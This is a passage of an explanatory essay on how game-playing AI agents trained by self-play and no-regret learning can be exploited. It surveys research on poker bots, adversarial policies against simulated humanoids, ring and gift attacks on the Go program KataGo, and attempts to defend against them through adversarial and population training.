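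There is also no program that can take any theorem and any margin of error and compute a day after which the agent's price for that theorem stays within the margin. The result therefore guarantees a lot about the agent's behavior in the limit but little about any agent that a developer could test. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it withstands every efficient trader only because it can work out their orders before it sets its prices, an advantage that developers rarely have over an attacker.

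### Learners with low regret

Much simpler algorithms can offer a guarantee against every opponent if the guarantee is more modest. They promise low regret, which is the difference between what the best single option would have earned over the whole period and what the learner did earn. If option i pays r(i, t) in round t, and the learner chooses option i_t in that round, then

Regret = max over i: Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(i_t, t)

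where the sums run over all the rounds so far. Computer scientists call a learner "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does.

Swap regret involves a more demanding comparison. It is the most the learner could have gained by following a fixed replacement rule, such as "whenever I chose B, choose C instead":

Swap regret = max over π: Σ [r(π(i_t), t) − r(i_t, t)]

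Here π is a rule that gives a replacement for each option, which may be the option itself.

Suppose a street vendor can set up at the market, the station or the beach. For the first 50 days he can make money only at the market, and he earns $100 a day there. For the next 50 days he can make money only at the beach, but he goes to the station and earns nothing. His total is $5,000. Staying at the market or the beach for all 100 days would also have made $5,000, so his regret is zero. But if he had gone to the beach every time he chose the station, he would have made $10,000, so his swap regret is $5,000.

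In zero-sum games, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to prevent exploitation. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that over many rounds no opponent can average more than the value of the game against such a learner. Abernethy and colleagues note that several standard no-regret algorithms are smoothed versions of fictitious play.

Trade is different because a buyer and a seller can both gain from a sale. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers an item in each round to a buyer that chooses its bids with a no-regret algorithm. The case is realistic, since the paper cites evidence that most advertisers on Bing behave as no-regret learners would. Many standard no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the option with the highest total payoff so far.

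In their example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 25 cents a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller instead gives the buyer the item for free whenever it bids $1 in the first 600 rounds, and charges $1 after that. The buyer learns the price only after bidding.

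By round 600, bidding $1 has an excellent record, so the buyer keeps bidding $1 after the price goes up. It keeps a separate record for each value of the item. When the item is worth 25 cents, the buyer now loses 75 cents on each purchase, and it stops bidding $1 around round 800, when its losses have used up its early gains. When the item is worth 50 cents, the early gains last until the end. The seller makes $400. The buyer has almost no regret, because at each value of the item it has done about as well as it would have with the best single bid.

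Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers a wider choice of bids can earn even more, taking almost all of the $600 that the item is worth to a mean-based buyer over the 1,200 rounds. She can plan the scheme before the first round, without knowing how often the buyer values the item at each amount. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several buyers competing for the same item.

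If the buyer never bids more than the item is worth to it, the $1 scheme fails, but a different auction still earns the seller $350. Braverman and colleagues offer a more general fix. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to copy its own behaviour at 25 cents and quit around round 800. They construct a learner that also has low regret about not copying itself in this way, and prove that no seller can get appreciably more from it than the best fixed price would earn, which is $300 here.

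Deng and colleagues obtain a similar result for games in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other side play its best response. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can average about this much against any no-regret learner. If the learner also has low swap regret, the opponent can't average more. A mean-based learner has no such protection, as a version of their example shows. In each cell, the opponent's payoff comes first and the learner's second:

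| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent chooses the row and has a Stackelberg value of zero. Suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose total payoff reaches 5. After the opponent switches, Left loses a point a round, so after about five rounds Right has the highest total, at zero, and the learner switches to it. Middle is now the best response, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half and would need the whole second half to recover them. The learner therefore stays with Right, and the opponent collects two points a round, for a total of nearly 1,000.

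The learner's ordinary regret is close to zero, because no single option would have earned it much more than the zero points it got. Its swap regret is about 495, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned one point per round.

Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to keep an opponent from earning substantially more than the Stackelberg value over time. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is a game in which an opponent keeps earning substantially more than that value. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the opponent's extra profit can take a very long time to fade even against a learner with low swap regret, and games with private information or several moves require stronger conditions.

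The buyer can be exploited this way even if its preferences are coherent. It wants the item and wants to keep its money, and it can't see the price until it has bid. The seller profits because the buyer's method of learning is predictable. Her scheme would not count as a money pump under Gustafsson's rule that a trader must not rely on knowledge the agent lacks. The buyer may not be worse off in every case, and Braverman and colleagues leave open whether an exploitable method could sometimes benefit both sides.

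The changes that exploitation forces on an agent therefore depend on which exploiters it meets. A mean-based learner is already safe, on average, from every opponent in a zero-sum game, so more training in such games would give it no reason to change. A strategic seller could still take nearly everything from it. In logical induction, the range of exploiters can be set explicitly. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on the traders' computing time would produce an agent that runs faster but reasons less well, because it would have to correct only the faults those traders could find. Dragonevskiy applies a similar idea to language models by ranking bettors by the size of their bets.

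## Are the strongest self-play agents still exploitable?

Robinson's theorem guarantees that one kind of self-play approaches an unbeatable strategy, but only in the limit, and few developers use that exact procedure. Researchers have frozen some of the strongest programs of their day and searched for opponents that could beat them, to find out how far real programs fall short. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2023, so its results describe programs that are no longer current.

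### Poker programs that lost more than a player who always folds

In 2016 the best programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em learned by counterfactual regret minimization, a form of self-play in which a program plays against itself and gradually shifts toward the choices that would have worked better. The full game has about 10^160 decision points, so developers trained their programs on a smaller version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. When playing the full game, a program matched each situation to the nearest one in the smaller version and played what it had learned there.

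Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested several of these programs with an exploiter they called local best response. The exploiter can look up how the program would act with any hand, and it uses this in four steps:

1. At the start, it treats every two-card hand the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it updates those probabilities. If the program usually raises with two aces and rarely with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces more likely.
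3. It calculates its average winnings from each possible bet, assuming that the program either folds at once or calls, and that nobody bets again.
4. It makes the most profitable bet, or folds if every option loses money.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot and the exploiter would win half the time if both players simply showed their cards. Checking is then worth $50. If it bets $100, the program folds the weaker half of its hands, and the exploiter wins only 40% of the time against the rest. The bet is worth

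0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (0.4 × $200 − 0.6 × $100) = $60

so the exploiter bets.

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets, the other is half its size, and players take turns making them, so a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750. The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker championship finished within 24 of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones, and each lost more than 3,180 to the exploiter, over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The third-placed program was the least exploitable of the four, although the second-placed one had beaten it in the championship.

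Another program in the study distinguished every hand but had trained with only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An exact best response limited to those options could win only 90 from it, but the exploiter won 2,403 when it used other bet sizes. The program played very well in the game it trained on, and little of that protection extended to bet sizes it had not seen in training.

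A stronger program, DeepStack, soon resisted this attack. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response lost to it by more than 350. This is weak evidence that DeepStack was hard to exploit, because local best response looks only one bet ahead and its results depend heavily on how researchers set it up. Against the second-placed program, for example, it won 763 when it could bet from the first round and 3,763 when it had to wait until the third. Timbers and colleagues later trained an exploiter without hand-written poker rules, and it won 1,259 from a reconstruction of the same program.

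### Humanoids that fell without being touched

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against randomly chosen past versions of its opponent, which should protect it from simple rock-paper-scissors cycles. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker from scratch, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to its network, and it trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner had.

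The new blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for the original. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Researchers call this an adversarial policy, meaning a strategy that beats one particular agent, often while playing badly by ordinary standards.

The runner might have been unprepared for any strange behaviour, so Gleave and colleagues also tried a blocker that moved at random and one that did nothing. Each won less than 1% of games. They then hid the blocker's position from the runner, which saw a fixed, typical starting position instead. The runner now won 99% of games against the new blocker, but its losses to the original blocker rose from 47% to 78%. So the new blocker had been winning because of what the runner could see of its body.

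An agent with coherent probabilities that maximizes expected utility never expects free information to make it worse off, because it can always ignore the information. Yet the runner did much worse when it could see. This shows that self-play had taught it to use information in a way that helped against familiar opponents but hurt against this one. Its probabilities could still have been coherent, since it may only have held false beliefs.

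The attack had limits. In a sumo game, where a player who falls loses immediately, the exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three opponents toppled over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the exploiter did worse than ordinary players. It also did much worse when both players were four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to pose.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the new blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Repeating the attack produced another blocker that lay flat and tripped the runner, winning at least as often as the first had. The retraining therefore protected the runner against only some attacks, though perhaps a fairly broad range of them, because the second blocker had to make physical contact to win. Retraining also made the runner worse against the original blocker.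 A runner retrained only against the first exploiter could no longer play the original blocker well, and one trained against both lost to the original in 57% of games.

### Attacking Go programs

These humanoids were good for simulated robots but not superhuman, so Go offered a harder test. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi entirely by self-play, and most strong Go programs since have copied its design. A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs candidate moves and an estimated chance of winning. The program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The number of positions it searches before each move is its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

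Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two versions of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move. The first version beat the second in about 77% of games. However, the exploiter trained against the first version beat it about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the second version's exploiter. A developer who chose between the two versions by their head-to-head results would have kept the more exploitable one.

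Training the exploiter in stages of increasing difficulty gave much better results. It first played AlphaZero with a single visit, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) puts this exploiter's win rate at 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The paper estimates that at 800 visits this AlphaZero was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman.

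Wang and colleagues removed that doubt by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The version they attacked was much stronger. Without search, it played about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits of search it was far stronger than any human.

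Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter much as KataGo's developers had trained KataGo. The main change was that every training game was between the exploiter and a frozen copy of KataGo. The exploiter learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Because it began with a random network, it would have lost every game to a strong opponent and learned little, so they started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The exploiter could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers.

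The exploiter's search also had to change. In ordinary self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. An exploiter that did this against KataGo would predict the wrong replies. Suppose a move sets a trap that most players avoid but KataGo falls into. A search that assumes a sensible reply will rate the move as a wasted turn, while one that uses KataGo's network to predict the reply will find that the trap works. Simulating KataGo's own search at every step would be more accurate, but it would multiply the computation by the number of KataGo's visits, so the exploiter usually relied on the network's first suggestion.

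### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones through the areas KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were lost and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo trained with, they count unless a player captures them. KataGo passed as if the game were over, the exploiter passed too, and the game ended. KataGo got no points for territory that still had the exploiter's stones in it, so the exploiter won with one corner.

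A little search made this attack less effective. Wang and colleagues stopped it by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new exploiter against the patched program.

The second exploiter found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones of the same colour by filling all the empty points next to it. The exploiter got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the exploiter's own, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

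| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The exploiter used 600 visits per move throughout, and giving it more didn't help. Training it took just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer.

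### A cycle in strength

The exploiter that beat KataGo was bad at Go. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice player, won both of his games against it, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. He also beat the first exploiter twice, each time by more than 250 points. The results therefore form a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, any professional would beat Wang, and Wang beats the exploiter. Wang had one advantage, because the exploiter's search still predicted his moves with KataGo's network. *Human games*, the team's page of game records, predicts that the exploiter would have lost even with an accurate model of him.

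Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade in real games as players improve, so that among very strong players the better one nearly always wins. Single-number ratings rely on a similar assumption. KataGo's losses show that a program can be rated far above every human and still lose almost every game to an opponent ranked near the bottom.

The weakness appeared in more than one program and did not depend on an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the exploiter's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it again after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a top human would almost never lose. Against Leela Zero, a Go program trained separately from KataGo, he won six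 of nine games at 4,096 visits.

The exploiter itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. These rates are high for an agent that loses to novices. In an online discussion, the team calculated that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human in 3.5% of games would rank among the best 250 in the world.

### Why KataGo misjudged rings

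David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network has dozens of layers, and in each one every point on the board can pass information only to its neighbours. To count a group's liberties, each stone could add the liberties it touches to the count it receives from one side, then pass the total along. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the count can come back to where it started and go round again. If the network counts a ring's three remaining liberties twice, it gets six, and the ring seems safe.

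A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which would take more of the network's capacity. Wu estimated that large rings in real danger come up in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simpler method rarely fails. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, appear constantly but don't cause errors.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation. His best evidence came from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, KataGo usually evaluated the position correctly. It also handled many other difficult fights in which groups race to capture each other, but this skill did not carry over to rings, even though human players often find the same tactics easy to follow there.

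The mechanism behind these failures is less certain than the rarity of such positions in self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, reports that the original attack also worked on a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that can pass information across the whole board at once. Neighbour-to-neighbour counting therefore can't be the whole explanation, although rarity in self-play could still account for both programs' failures. Other participants in the discussion suspected that self-play itself was the cause.

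### Two prices for the same chess position

KataGo's fall from a 99% estimated chance of winning to certain defeat shows that its estimates were wrong, but not that they were incoherent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked directly for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

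They compared pairs of positions that ought to get the same rating. A position without pawns or castling, for example, is equally good for a player if someone rotates the board. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win. Even the program's own recommended move should leave its rating almost unchanged, since the rating is supposed to assume best play. With 400 visits, Leela's ratings differed as follows:

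| Change to the position | Pairs tested | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White could now force checkmate.

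These are failures of coherent probability. Suppose Leela traded tickets that pay $1 if White can force a win, at 40 cents for one position and 60 cents for its rotation. A trader could buy the first ticket, sell the second and keep 20 cents whether or not White can force a win. Like the agent that has not worked out a digit of π, Leela could have avoided the loss only by recognising that two claims are logically equivalent, though here the equivalence is obvious even to a beginner.

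Fluri and colleagues also compared random testing with a search that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's contradictions larger. At 1,600 visits, ratings differed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of random positions and in 0.09% of those the search tried, though the search found fewer small contradictions than random testing did. Using eight times as many visits cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, a chess program with a different design, also gave contradictory ratings on every type of check.

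An ordinary opponent can't exploit most of these inconsistencies, because nobody can rotate the board mid-game. Self-play penalizes Leela when a wrong rating leads to a bad move, but not for inconsistent ratings alone. Designers can reduce some inconsistencies without using an opponent. By default, KataGo averages its network's suggestions over rotated and reflected boards. This makes its play more consistent across those boards, but it still lost to the cyclic attack.

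### Small games with known answers

In most chess and Go positions, nobody knows the best move, so researchers can show that a program errs only when someone finds a mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses two games that a computer can solve exactly, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

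Researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs by self-play, had them play 60 games against themselves in each setting, and checked every move they could against the exact solution. In Connect Four, the program chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in every game. It found a best move in only 33 of 56 random positions. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of these mistakes would not have changed the result, but others turned won positions into draws or losses.

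The contrast was sharper in Chomp. On square boards, where the first player can win by a simple mirroring strategy, the program played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues traced. On a 10-by-11 board, it chose a winning move less than half the time when it had one, and its first move was a mistake in all 60 games. The first player can always force a win in Chomp from the start, so a perfect opponent could have won every one of those games. The program was playing against itself, however, and repeatedly made errors that gave the winning position back to the other side.

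Kong and colleagues then added a second training signal that rewarded the network for agreeing with the solver. On the 10-by-11 board, the program played all 60 games perfectly, so this kind of network could learn winning play. On a 9-by-10 board, it played 34 of 60 games perfectly. In Connect Four it improved to 84.9% but still played no perfect games, so better feedback was not always enough. These programs were much smaller than KataGo, and their error rates are weak evidence of how often a leading program goes wrong. But they show that self-play can settle into a style in which both sides make the same mistakes and neither exploits them.

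### The condition self-play did not meet

Self-play in Go met at least three of the five conditions for exploitation to reform an agent. The cyclic attack consists of legal moves, so an opponent could bring about the losing situation. Capturing the ring wins the game, and training rewards winning. A loss also changes the network. Wu reported that after KataGo's developers set a few tenths of a percent of self-play games to start from positions that already contained rings, the network's evaluations of rings shifted dramatically within two months, though this early defence was only partly successful.

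The second condition failed because no self-play opponent found the weakness. KataGo played against copies or recent versions of itself, which also misjudged rings as safe. A player that rates a ring as safe has no reason to attack it, so the attack almost never happened in training and the network was almost never penalized for the error. The runner's past opponents had likewise never learned to win by lying down. Arguably, the first condition failed too, because a self-play opponent is not really an exploiter.

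The third condition also failed in poker, because a program that trains with four betting options can't lose to a fifth during training, however good its opponent is. The third and fourth conditions both fail for Leela's contradictory evaluations of rotated boards.

An exploiter trained from scratch found KataGo's weakness using less than a seventh of KataGo's own training budget. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the professionals and hobbyists who had practiced against the program since 2019 had exploited it before.

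## Did training Go programs against their exploiters work?

Self-play left KataGo open to the cyclic attack because none of its training opponents could attack rings. One remedy is to train against opponents or on positions that expose the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of this remedy and a third defence that changed the type of neural network. All three kinds of program did well against the original exploiter but lost to new exploiters trained against them.

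### Starting self-play from ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack to start 0.08% of its self-play games. Go players online then found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too, which raised the share.

This defence worked against the original exploiter. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of its games against that exploiter without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter further against the May 2023 network, the exploiter won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

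Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this adversarial training. To save compute, they fine-tuned existing exploiters rather than training new ones.

| KataGo network | Exploiter's method | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
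| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the original exploiter's win rate against the defended program from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence. Judging by the compute figures they list, this seems to be the attack on the May 2024 network, presumably with KataGo using less search than in the table. The last stage of that attack took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo up to that point.

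### A gift of two stones

The gift attack has nothing to do with rings. To encourage a new strategy, Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original exploiter that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The attack has four steps:

1. The exploiter leaves a group of stones that KataGo has surrounded and should eventually capture.
2. KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own in that area, which lets the exploiter capture both.
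3. KataGo needs to capture one stone back immediately, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which a rule called superko forbids.
4. The exploiter uses the delay to make its group safe.

Giving away the stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. In one game shown on *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the team's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 344 it gave away two stones, which revived a group that should have died. It made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and this decided the game.

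KataGo's network receives information about which moves superko forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the trap. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the research, Wu reports that changing the superko rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The choice of rule matters in fewer than one position in a thousand. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as safe and never learned the exception.

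The disaster is only two or three moves away, so a little more search usually reveals it, and the exploiter's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine copied the attack successfully when KataGo used one visit per move, but failed when it used 256 and 512.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift exploiter's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games, and the ring exploiter's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the larger-ring exploiter, which beat the new network more often than the previous ring exploiter had beaten the old one. Its attack was also easier for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win against the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the earlier ring attack. With the larger ring, he beat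 the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that people already know about, so Tseng and colleagues also tried to automate the whole process. They took a 2022 version of KataGo with no adversarial training, paired it with the original exploiter, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the program until it stops improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself.
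2. Freeze the program and train the exploiter against it until the exploiter wins most games or reaches its compute limit.

At 256 visits, each version of the program soon won more than 95% of its games against the exploiter it was training on, though rarely all of them. The final version beat every earlier exploiter, probably because its training data still included games from all the previous rounds.

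Every exploiter in the series used a ring of stones. The main difference was the group inside it, which was very large in round two, small in rounds four to six, and a compact diamond in round nine. To a human player these are minor variations that call for the same defence. But the ninth exploiter, trained against the final program, won 59% of games when the program used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the exploiter had never trained against more than 512. Training it and all the earlier exploiters took 26% of the compute used to train the final program.

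An outside attacker would not have those earlier exploiters to build on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another exploiter that started, like the gift exploiter, from a version that did not yet use rings. It reinvented the ring attack in a form that leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture ("atari"). Training it took less than 5% of the final program's compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another exploiter, which opened by passing for several moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on this experiment, offers guesses about the purpose of the passes but no firm explanation.

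The ninth exploiter's wins show that deep search did not make the program safe, even though the atari exploiter failed at 4,096 visits. Earlier in the series, the exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did badly against programs using as few as 16 visits, but the ninth exploiter later beat all of those programs, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier exploiters had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a program is robust, especially because training an exploiter is so unpredictable. The original exploiter made little progress for several hundred days of computing before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

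### A different kind of network

Tseng and colleagues trained the third defence, a vision transformer, from scratch by self-play, without any examples of the cyclic attack. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original exploiter, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This attack took substantial computing, since the fine-tuning needed 409 days on one graphics chip, compared with 563 for the transformer's own training. But Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

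Longer self-play training made the transformer stronger at ordinary Go but also more vulnerable to the original exploiter. A small conventional network trained for comparison showed the same pattern. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself is the cause, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

### Patches or repairs

The nine-round experiment met all five conditions for exploitation to reform an agent, but the training still seems to have fixed specific weaknesses rather than the general problem.

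The training made the final program harder to attack. The original exploiter took 2,223 days of computing and won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. The ninth exploiter took 7,337 days in total, more than three times as much, and won 59%. Still, the last round accounted for only 1,005 of those days, so an attacker who already had the eighth exploiter could have trained the ninth with less than half the computing the original took.

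KataGo's main training run gives a less favourable comparison. The larger-ring exploiter took 3,671 days of computing, about two-thirds more than the original. But KataGo's own training had nearly doubled in cost by then, so as a share of that total the attack became slightly cheaper, falling from 10% to 9%. (Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost than Wang and colleagues did, which is why the original attack comes to 10% here and not 14%.)

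Defending against known attacks took much less computing than training the exploiters. Over the nine rounds, training the program took 282 days of computing and training the exploiters took 5,114, about 18 times as much. There were also signs that the program learned more than how to counter the attacks in its training data. It steadily improved through round four against a ring exploiter it had never faced in training, which Tseng and colleagues had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, but it stopped improving after that.

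In most of the ring attacks, a player can save the ring by capturing the stones inside it first. A human beginner who understood this defence against one version would almost certainly manage it against the others, but neither program seems to have learned anything so general. The ninth exploiter also beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two programs shared this weakness even though they had trained on different collections of rings.

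Wu's explanation is that rings come in an enormous number of tactically different forms. A ring may be large or small, the group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the groups around it may take more or fewer moves to capture. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play covers them far better. Once an exploiter finds one or two forms that work, its training doesn't push it to find others. Training against the exploiter therefore corrects the program's play against those forms but not against many others.

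More adversarial training might eventually cover enough forms of attack, but it can weaken the program in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final program from the nine rounds lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from. It remained far stronger than any human, so this loss of strength may be a reasonable tradeoff for security, though it would be less acceptable to a developer who mainly wants the strongest program for ordinary games.

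The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks of a larger design that month, but the researchers didn't attack those because they would have had to adapt their software. Tseng and colleagues published the final version of the paper in April 2025, so its results are evidence about adversarial training in general, but only indirect evidence about the networks KataGo uses in late 2026.

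### Training against more kinds of opponent

Tseng and colleagues suggest training exploiters with less compute, so that a program can be trained against many more of them, or finding training methods that generalize better from a few. They also mention programs that keep learning during an attack, and policy-space response oracles, a method that trains programs against a growing pool of opponents.

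A simpler way to broaden the range of opponents is to train one agent against many at once. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tried this in two small games. The opponents all had the same design and goal, and differed only in their networks' random starting weights. Training alternated between the main agent and its opponents. The researchers then froze the main agent and measured how long a new exploiter had to train to beat it.

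In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Against an agent trained by self-play, exploiters needed on average less than 60% of the agent's own training time to beat it. They needed almost twice as long against an agent trained with 80 opponents. Each of those opponents trained for as long as the main agent, so the total amount of training was about 80 times that of the agent alone. Each added opponent also helped less as the population grew.

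Population training did not clearly protect agents better than self-play against exploiters that trained for longer. Exploiters that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while exploiters of the self-play agents got worse after a while. Results varied a lot around these averages, and some self-play agents were hard to beat.

The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. The defender knows which, and the attacker has to work it out by watching the defender move. Czempin and Gleave found no successful exploiter in the original game. They then let the players send each other any of 50 signals that had no effect on the rules or the score. A player could safely ignore these signals, but exploiters could now beat agents trained by self-play. Training with two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using 16 gave no clear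 further benefit.

Czempin and Gleave think the difference between the games may come from the number of distinct strategies, since Simple Push has only a handful. If the number of opponents an agent needs grows with the number of strategies, using such populations to cover every form of ring in Go would take a lot of compute. They ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if each were trained to be as different as possible from the rest.

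AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top "Grandmaster" rank at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a more deliberate mixture of opponents, which its developers called a league. The main agents trained to beat the whole league, which included past versions of themselves and two kinds of exploiter. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, even with strategies that would have lost to everyone else. League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the league as a whole. This design supplies the hostile search that self-play lacks. But AlphaStar's rank reflects its results against human players and doesn't measure how exploitable it was.

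A developer can also train a program on more varied positions without training any exploiters. AlphaZero starts every self-play game from the opening position and deliberately varies its moves mostly in the first few turns, so it may never see many positions that could arise later. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduced Go-Exploit, which saves positions in an archive and starts many of its training games from them. One version saves positions from earlier games, and another saves positions the program considered in its search, including ones it never reached in play.

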